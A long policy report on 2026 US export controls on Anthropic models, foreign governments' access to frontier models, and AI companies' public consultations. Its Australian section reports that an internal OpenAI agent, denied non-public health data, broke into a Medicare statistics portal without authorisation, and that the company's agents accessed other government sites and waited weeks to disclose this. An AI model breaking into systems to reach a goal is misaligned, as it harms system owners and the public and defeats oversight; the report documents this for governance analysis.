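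One legal problem is that the letter went further than the main regulation it cited, which concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick restricted access for all foreigners and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. The House members asked whether the department had followed that law's consultation and public-notice process. Kessler said in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and were not required to.

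A larger question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Suppose a Canadian student in Boston types a question into Fable 5. She gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. To apply this rule to the student, the government would have to show that answering her question gives her the technology.

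The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that it does. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not enough, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

The government's best counterargument may be distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But if object code does not count as a controlled release just because someone could reconstruct the program from it, a model's answers may not count as one just because a rival could use them for distillation.

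Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make, that some of the model's answers, such as detailed help with building attack software, might themselves count as controlled technology. That could justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block those answers, so restricting the whole model was the only way to stop them.

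He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to the remote use of American technology, which suggests that many legislators did not think existing law clearly covered such use. The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights, because they have access to the technology itself.

An export attorney writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* called the government's case persuasive because, if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but the government would still need legal power over the kind of access it stopped.

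No court decided these questions. Legion, a legal technology company that uses Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. A restriction that short can seriously damage a company and still end before a judge rules on it.

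Anthropic's separate lawsuit against the Pentagon suggests that challenging the export controls in court would be difficult. A divided federal appeals court accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. But that case concerned what the government itself buys, while the export controls restricted sales to everyone else.

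Free speech is another possible ground for a challenge. Legion argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials". American sanctions law protects such materials, but the export-control law that Lutnick used does not have the same protection. Anthropic might have tried to use that law's exception for software that is already widely available.

Others would rely directly on the First Amendment. Preston Byrne, whom thezvi quotes, argues that people who use a language model are both speaking and listening, so the government cannot control how they use it. Ball also wants courts to consider whether creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, though he does not claim that the models themselves have rights. Thezvi doubts that these arguments would succeed, because the government already regulates many things that are just as close to speech. He also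 predicts that if courts protected every use of a model, the government would instead try to stop companies from training powerful models.

The strength of a free-speech claim would probably depend on what officials restricted. A limit on working attack code would be easier to defend than an order about what a model may say on politics. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that officials could secretly demand political changes to a model as a condition of release, though he does not report that they have.

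### Is this a licensing system?

Conner thinks that it is. His argument has four main steps:

1. A government has a licensing system in practice if it sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when companies may release them.
2. The Trump administration now does all three. Conner points to its secret framework, the export controls on Anthropic and the approval of GPT-5.6. He accepts that no single action creates a licensing system but argues that together they do.
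3. Developers cannot freely refuse, because the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to all of them.
4. Congress never explicitly gave the president this power, and the public cannot see how he uses it.

Conner concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could secretly use the power to restrict models to favour allies. For example, officials could give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure and court review.

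People with different politics have made related criticisms. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, saw a rule-of-law problem and also called on Congress to act. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asked whether the government can now use a "kill-switch" on American AI companies whenever someone finds a flaw. Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but on the basis of outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism.

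The administration can point out that Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing, but Lutnick acted under a different law. Kessler connected that law to the order when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary process. His remark is strong evidence for Conner's third step because he runs export controls.

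The government lifted the controls after 18 days, which weakens the claim that Anthropic still needs a licence, but not the claim that officials can decide when a model may be sold. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick expressly kept the option of adjusting the restrictions again, so a company planning its next launch has to take that into account.

Companies may also cooperate for their own reasons. OpenAI wanted a predictable process and had its own concerns about safeguards. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with those plans. Both companies benefit when government specialists find flaws before criminals do. It is therefore hard to know how much of their cooperation comes from fear of another export-control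 letter.

Conner's first step also uses a broader meaning of licensing than usual. Anthropic did not need any authority's approval to launch Fable 5. The order has no clearance procedure, although the think tank CEPA described the model as "cleared by the government before launch". Anthropic legally needed a licence only after the letter of 12 June, and only to provide the models to foreigners. OpenAI waited for approval of GPT-5.6, although no published legal order required it to.

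The government's power is therefore closer to an occasional veto than a full licensing system. Officials can leave most releases alone and stop one they object to, and they have published no standard for when they will object. The possibility of a veto may still influence every developer's plans. Anthropic is the only company known to have refused a request to withdraw a model, and it received a binding order the same day.

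## What are governments outside the United States told?

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government usually learns about their models before other governments do, and it can restrict who receives them abroad. The EU and China require companies to give them information about the models they offer there. Most other governments depend on what the companies choose to tell them. In 2026 even Britain, a close ally with a skilled testing laboratory, found that it could lose early access to American models. In Australia, OpenAI took at least four weeks to report that one of its agents had broken into a government website.

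### Foreign access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave about 200 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. They included Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the cloud company AWS, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. At least one foreign government body, UK AISI, also tested the model.

Anthropic invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join them but told it on 12 June, the day of the US export-control letter, that it could no longer have access, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and did not mention Mythos Preview. A week later, some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, still had access to the preview, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

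Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep access. Techzine inferred that the company judged each organisation separately, with the export restrictions in mind. If so, the letter affected more than the two models it named. A company in a dispute with its own government has good reason not to give a foreign agency a similar model. The partial lifting of the controls two weeks later still excluded foreign organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

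The EU's AI Office can demand documents about a model's risks, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, cannot use those documents to search European systems for flaws before attackers get similar tools. Financial regulators can also lack access to the model. A bank in Anthropic's programme can use the model to check its own software, but its membership does not give access to its regulator or help the banks Anthropic did not choose.

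### The request to test in America first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official claimed that the policy applied to every new frontier model and justified it by saying "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

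Anthropic appears to have complied. It launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for American organisations only and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had the model, which means Anthropic had not singled out Britain.

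Anthropic's reason for holding the model back is less clear. The date of the White House request is not public, so the request may have come after the launch. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after the accident in UK AISI's July test. British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, which would make the decision partly commercial.

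OpenAI declined to comment on the request. The company had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, which seems to conflict with the official's claim about every new frontier model. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to American officials, so both accounts could be true if the Americans had finished their testing first.

The United States has a plausible security reason for testing models first. Every laboratory that receives a powerful hacking model is another place it could leak from, and the July accident showed that UK AISI's systems were not perfectly secure. But if American officials take their full 30 days and the company then releases the model immediately, British findings would come too late to be used before the launch. The US government would also lose early findings from a laboratory much better funded than CAISI.

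The request was awkward for Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety. His government played down the effect and said the institute was still working closely with American officials and companies.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December, which fits the Telegraph's account but does not show that the testing took place before release or before an American review. Even if the White House has withdrawn its objection, developers can still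 refuse to give UK AISI early access.

### OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Britain knew which model it was missing. Australia did not know for almost three months that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its systems. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed much of this sequence:

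- 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia): An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It opened both public and non-public files.
- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach. The team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.
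- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff noticed the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.
- 19 September: The news had now reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
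- The following week: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach.
- 6 October: OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

OpenAI explained in its email that the model had found a way to make the server follow instructions without a password. The model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

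At the hearing, Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He accepted that it should have sent even partial information much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no such cases in Australia.

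The way OpenAI reported the breach added to the delay. The company emailed a public inbox, and the news took another nine days to reach the officials responsible for national cybersecurity. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had already recorded the breach by then, though it is unclear whether Altman knew about it. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours, compared with two and a half years before AI. If that figure is roughly right, both OpenAI and the Australian government were far too slow.

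### What Australian law required

Australia had no AI-specific law requiring OpenAI to report the breach. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia either, because those reports go to the AI Office, not to the country whose systems an agent has entered.

The legality of the breach itself is less certain. HeadTopics wrote that the agent had broken no current law, but no court has decided the question. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

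On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One was to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions, without having to show that anyone there intended the agent to break in.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes another recommendation, which was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this recommendation created no duty and set no starting date. The government went further in its own announcement, promising a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report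 cyber incidents "rapidly". It planned to give details of the new standards by the end of 2026 and introduce them to parliament in 2027. Until they become law, Australia depends on companies to report such incidents voluntarily.

The government published the review's recommendations but not its full text, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Services Australia, which had taken a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email, helped carry out the review. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell how critically the reviewers examined the government's own mistakes.

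### What the parliamentary inquiry recommended

Parliament had set up a separate inquiry into AI on 20 August, before the government knew about the breach, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). On 12 October, the inquiry's committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

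The committee's final report made 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. It suggests giving the outside experts "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. Someone with that access at OpenAI might have learned about the Medicare breach in August. But the expert would also have needed permission to tell Australia, since reporting only to the company or its home government would not have helped.

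The final report also addresses companies' fear that an early admission will lead to a fine. Regulators could not base penalties on information that a company had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. This would encourage companies to report before they know all the facts, which OpenAI had failed to do. However, a regulator might then have to prove that its evidence did not come from the company's report.

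None of these recommendations changes the law.

### Bargaining power without a frontier developer

Australia's main source of power is access to its market. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the country's planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there. Australia could use this power even over models that Australians cannot buy. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale, but OpenAI sells other products in Australia, and the government could require it to report all such incidents as a condition of continuing to sell them. A small country has to use this power carefully, because a company that finds the conditions too burdensome could launch there late or not at all.

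The government also wants companies to train models in Australia, partly because it expects local training to give it more "access and influence". The committee's proposal for early access relies on the same idea and would not cover models trained elsewhere. The committee also wants companies to pay Australian writers and artists for training material. Each added requirement gives companies less reason to train in Australia, since they can compare its terms with those of other countries.

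Governments that test models well can give companies a reason to share them early. UK AISI's findings, for example, have helped developers repair their safeguards. But the institute's skill at testing did not protect it when the White House objected, and such skill takes time to build. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the qualified people will come from.

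Governments can also set terms when they buy goods and services. A contract for a chatbot in government offices could require the supplier to report any incident involving Australian systems within a day, even if a different model caused it. A company can refuse such terms and lose the contract, so this works best when the government is a large customer.

Smaller countries can also share the work of testing. The Australian committee suggests that companies training models overseas could meet its evaluation requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. One thorough test could then serve several governments. The institutes would need to agree on what to test and share the results, as the American and British institutes did for OpenAI's o1. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States,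 already issue joint warnings. In June they warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, according to ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026).

But a shared warning does not give anyone access to a model, and a network that relies on American models can lose them if the US government objects. The Australian committee heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access even between close allies, and it recommended support for adapting open-weight models in Australia. No foreign government can withdraw a model that Australians have already downloaded, but Australia would not learn anything from downloaded models about unreleased ones like the agent that entered its Medicare portal.

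## How have AI companies consulted the public?

Individual users have little to bargain with, whereas a government can offer a developer contracts, market access or a skilled testing laboratory. Users can complain or leave after a launch, but they usually get a say earlier only if the company asks them.

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have asked groups of roughly 900 to 1,500 people how AI models should behave. The answers have shaped research and some of OpenAI's written rules. In the exercises described here, no company asked participants whether or when it should release a model.

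### OpenAI's grants for democratic methods

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) limited these rules to those "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose the winning teams, whose members came from 12 countries.

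OpenAI was funding methods for consulting the public rather than seeking answers to particular questions, so there was no single sample of participants. A team called Inclusive.AI gave people voting tokens to spread over many statements, so they could show how strongly they felt about each. Another team, Collective Dialogues, looked for policies that people with opposing politics could accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

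The teams also had problems that affect any consultation of this kind. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A single survey can therefore go out of date quickly. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more enthusiastic about how models behaved. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, also held discussions in person, but speech-recognition software transcribed several Filipino languages poorly.

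Majority voting also caused problems. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few participants felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. They were outvoted and strongly disagreed with the results.

OpenAI published the grant-funded teams' code and set up a "Collective Alignment" team to collect public views and build them into its models. It did not report that the grants had changed a product. Critics question whether company consultations are more than public relations, as VentureBeat did in the headline *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*

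### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles. In this method, called Constitutional AI, an AI model picks the possible answer that better fits a principle, and the company uses those choices to train the final model. Anthropic compiled its original list from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write another list.

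*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The participants therefore represented Americans who already knew something about generative AI.

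The researchers used a modified version of Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. Participants read short statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each. After casting 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants wrote another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.

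Polis then places each participant on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides them into clusters. In this experiment it found two clusters, one nearly twice as large as the other.

The researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which rewards agreement across groups. For each group, they estimated the probability that a randomly chosen member would agree with a statement, then multiplied the groups' probabilities together. The usual estimate for one group is:

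(agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

The extra numbers keep a few votes from counting too much. If only one person in a group has voted and that person agrees, the estimate is two-thirds rather than 100%.

Suppose that a group of 60 people and a group of 40 vote on two statements, and that everyone votes on both:

| | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Total agree votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 58 agree: 59/62 = 0.95 | 14 agree: 15/42 = 0.36 | 72 | 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.34 |
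| Statement B | 42 agree: 43/62 = 0.69 | 28 agree: 29/42 = 0.69 | 70 | 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48 |

Statement A has more supporters, but Statement B ranks higher because most people in both groups accept it. The larger group alone cannot make a statement rank first.

The cut-off in the real experiment was 0.723, much higher than either score. The researchers chose it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. If two groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85% support in each to reach that score. More than a third of the ideas could still pass because participants agreed about most things, with a median score of 0.70.

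*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The scoring reduces this problem, but it protects a minority only if the software recognises that minority as a separate group. If 10 people in a group of 100 strongly oppose a statement but otherwise vote like everyone else, the group's score is still close to 0.9. A small number of people with an unusual stake in one rule, such as users with a particular disability, could be outvoted this way.

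About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public's version put more weight on accessibility for people with disabilities and on objective, impartial answers. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

To find out whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two scored within half a percentage point of each other on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness, though the model with Anthropic's constitution did slightly better on harmlessness.

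The models also handled controversial questions differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly guided model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. On political opinion surveys, however, the publicly guided model declined to give a view more often, which made its answers two to three percentage points less representative of every political group. The participants had asked for an impartial model, which is different from one that reflects the public's opinions.

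Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely a model followed its constitution. They also left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve, although such conflicts are often the hardest part of writing rules.

The participants' votes largely determined the public constitution, which gave them more power than most consultations do. But the researchers decided which statements counted, and only 275 remained after they removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution cannot give a model the ability to report anything. They would probably also have rejected a statement that Anthropic should not release a model until outside experts had tested it, because the process could only produce rules for how a model answers.

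The resulting model was also experimental, and Anthropic could still decide whether to adopt any of the public's principles for the Claude that customers use.

### Meta's deliberative polls

Meta used a different method, deliberative polling, to ask the public about chatbots. The method measures people's opinions before and after they consider a question, which respondents to an ordinary poll may never have done. Organisers first survey a representative sample. They then give participants the arguments for and against each proposal, let them discuss these in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. A control group answers both surveys but does not join the discussion. If support for a proposal rises by ten percentage points among participants and by three in the control group, the discussion probably accounts for about seven.

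In October 2023 Meta held a "Community Forum" on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. They asked participants what principles should guide how chatbots engage with users. Meta chose four countries, Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, where the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,545 participants and another 1,108 people for the control group. Over a weekend, the participants discussed 38 proposals in online video groups. Software moderated the discussions, and an advisory committee had checked the briefing material.

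The questions about personal data produced some of the clearest results. The table shows the share of participants in favour before and after the discussion, from *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
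| They use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| They use the user's online activity to personalise answers | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |
| They use online activity with the user's permission | 84% → 83% | 59% → 58% | 72% → 80% | 68% → 71% |

Participants were much more willing to share data if the chatbot's maker informed them or asked first. In Germany, the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind about sharing online activity, but adding wording about permission to the question raised support by 26 points. A company that asked only one version of the question could get very different answers depending on the wording it chose.

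Discussion changed some opinions more. Before the forum, 34% of the American participants wanted a chatbot to remind users that it was a bot every time it answered. Afterwards 19% did, and more participants preferred occasional reminders. Participants in all four countries also became more positive about AI, though by less than five points everywhere except Spain.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to each country's general population, because the participants were highly representative and YouGov weighted the answers. But only about a third of the 16,344 people YouGov interviewed were interested in taking part, and 39% of those the organisers invited turned up. Weighting can correct for too many young people or graduates, but it cannot easily correct for an unusual interest in chatbots. The control group does not solve this problem, because its members had also said they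 were interested.

The volunteers seem to have been unusual. About 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum. In March 2023, according to a survey that Huang and colleagues cite, only 58% of Americans had even heard of ChatGPT. Chatbots became more popular between the survey and the forum, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

Meta held another forum in October 2024, asking 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), the two main questions were how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users" and how agents and users should interact. The organisers assumed in the first question that Meta would offer proactive, personalised agents.

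It is hard to tell what Meta did with the answers. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), one of Meta's governance directors, said the company's teams were reviewing the 2023 results because these could help them plan future work, but she did not name a product that had changed. A Meta representative told the news site Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but that the company was still working out how to bring the public's views into its decisions.

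Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss it and understand why it was adopted. Meta let people discuss the proposals and published their opinions in detail. To meet the second part of that standard, it would also have to say which proposals it accepted or rejected, and why.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

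OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, for example when a user asks for political material or medical advice. OpenAI wanted a public discussion of the first version in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people then influenced some of the changes that OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

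In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a fuller study, again with about 1,000 people. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, they each reviewed between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each request and explaining their choices.

OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

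The 80% figure measures how often people preferred the same answers as a model applying the Model Spec, not how many people approve of the Spec. If OpenAI counted each pair of answers separately, random rankings would agree with people's half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. It might have agreed with people fairly often even when applying a different document.

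OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model searched the responses for patterns, suggested changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. However, having a researcher read every response would be difficult if OpenAI consulted many more people.

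The proposals then went through an internal review. OpenAI's staff considered the participants' preferences alongside its safety policy, its product plans and risks that the survey could not show. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's announcement, lists three decisions:

- **Political content for a general audience: adopted.** OpenAI clarified that its models may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician. The material must not exploit the particular characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.
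- **Political content tailored to particular people: not adopted.** Many participants wanted more of this, but OpenAI thought there was a substantial risk that someone would use it to target individuals on a large scale.
- **Erotica for consenting adults: deferred.** A large share of participants supported it, and OpenAI had already said that it intended to allow it eventually. The company wanted to do more research and product work first.

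The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule. Allowing tailored political content would have changed the policy, and OpenAI overruled the participants on it. Its concern was serious. Participants ranked four answers to a single request, which gave them no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million such requests. But that was a result of OpenAI's survey design. In a deliberative poll, participants could have learned about the danger of mass targeting before giving their views, and their support might have fallen.

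OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its proposed rules matched what they had meant, which it lists as a limitation of the study. It also said it would be less likely to accept public proposals about its highest-level rules, which customers cannot override. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) concludes that the company, rather than the public, still largely determines a model's fundamental values.

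In addition to changes to the Model Spec, the study produced about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 of the requests. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published these criteria in *CoVal* in January 2026. Participants wrote many of them. The criteria help to explain why people prefer one answer to another, and some of them conflict. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context.

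The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. They acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants, so it has a weakness similar to the one in Anthropic's experiment.

To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. About 300 of these people had not taken part before. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore predict a group's average preference better than an individual member's.

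Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They offer the data as a way to measure how far a model's behaviour differs from what people want, so publishing it does not commit OpenAI to changing its models to match.

### What the companies asked, and what they did not

All these participants count as consulted on the scale of influence used earlier. Anthropic's participants came closest to making decisions, but only about an experimental model. None of the participants could veto a product.

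| Exercise | Who gave views | What they were asked | What the company did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Varied by team | What rules AI systems should follow | Set up a team to collect public views |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | What principles a chatbot should follow | Trained an experimental model |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | What principles should guide chatbots' engagement with users | Reviewed the results for future work |
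| Meta's forum, 2024 | 887 people in five countries | How AI agents should serve and interact with users | No product change reported in the sources above |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which answers to sensitive requests are best | Adopted some changes, declined or deferred others |
| *CoVal*, 2026 | The same people, then 982 for the test | What a good answer should do or avoid | Published the data for research |

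These questions were about how models should behave. They overlap with one part of a release decision, the choice of safeguards, because a rule about what a model refuses to do is a safeguard. They did not cover whether or when to release a model, or who should get it first.

Some consultations have asked questions that a company could treat as being about whether to launch a feature. Meta asked whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots. OpenAI's participants gave their views on erotica, but OpenAI kept the decision about timing for itself.

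During the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, the public could email OpenAI before it published the larger versions, but OpenAI did not run an organised survey.

Companies have practical reasons for consulting the public about how models behave rather than whether to release them. Anyone can compare two answers to a question about politics, but to judge whether a model with strong hacking abilities is ready for release, people would need to understand test results that a company may want to keep secret. A company can also change a rule about behaviour at any time, while it can lose customers by delaying a launch. Even so, a company could ask, without revealing any test results, whether hospitals or banks should get a model before the general public, or how much outside testing people expect before a launch.

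The evidence covers only exercises that three companies chose to publish, so a developer may have asked the public about a release elsewhere. These companies could have asked, since Meta's participants discussed 38 proposals with arguments on both sides, and one of those proposals could have been about a release.

Timing also limited the participants' influence. OpenAI published its survey results on 27 August 2025, the same month it released GPT-5, and one of the four answers to each request came from GPT-4o, which was already in use. The new rules could affect later models because the Model Spec is not tied to a single release. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company as still investing in collective alignment. Future participants could therefore help shape models that do not exist yet, if OpenAI consults them early enough and asks about the important choices.

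## When has public reaction changed a product?

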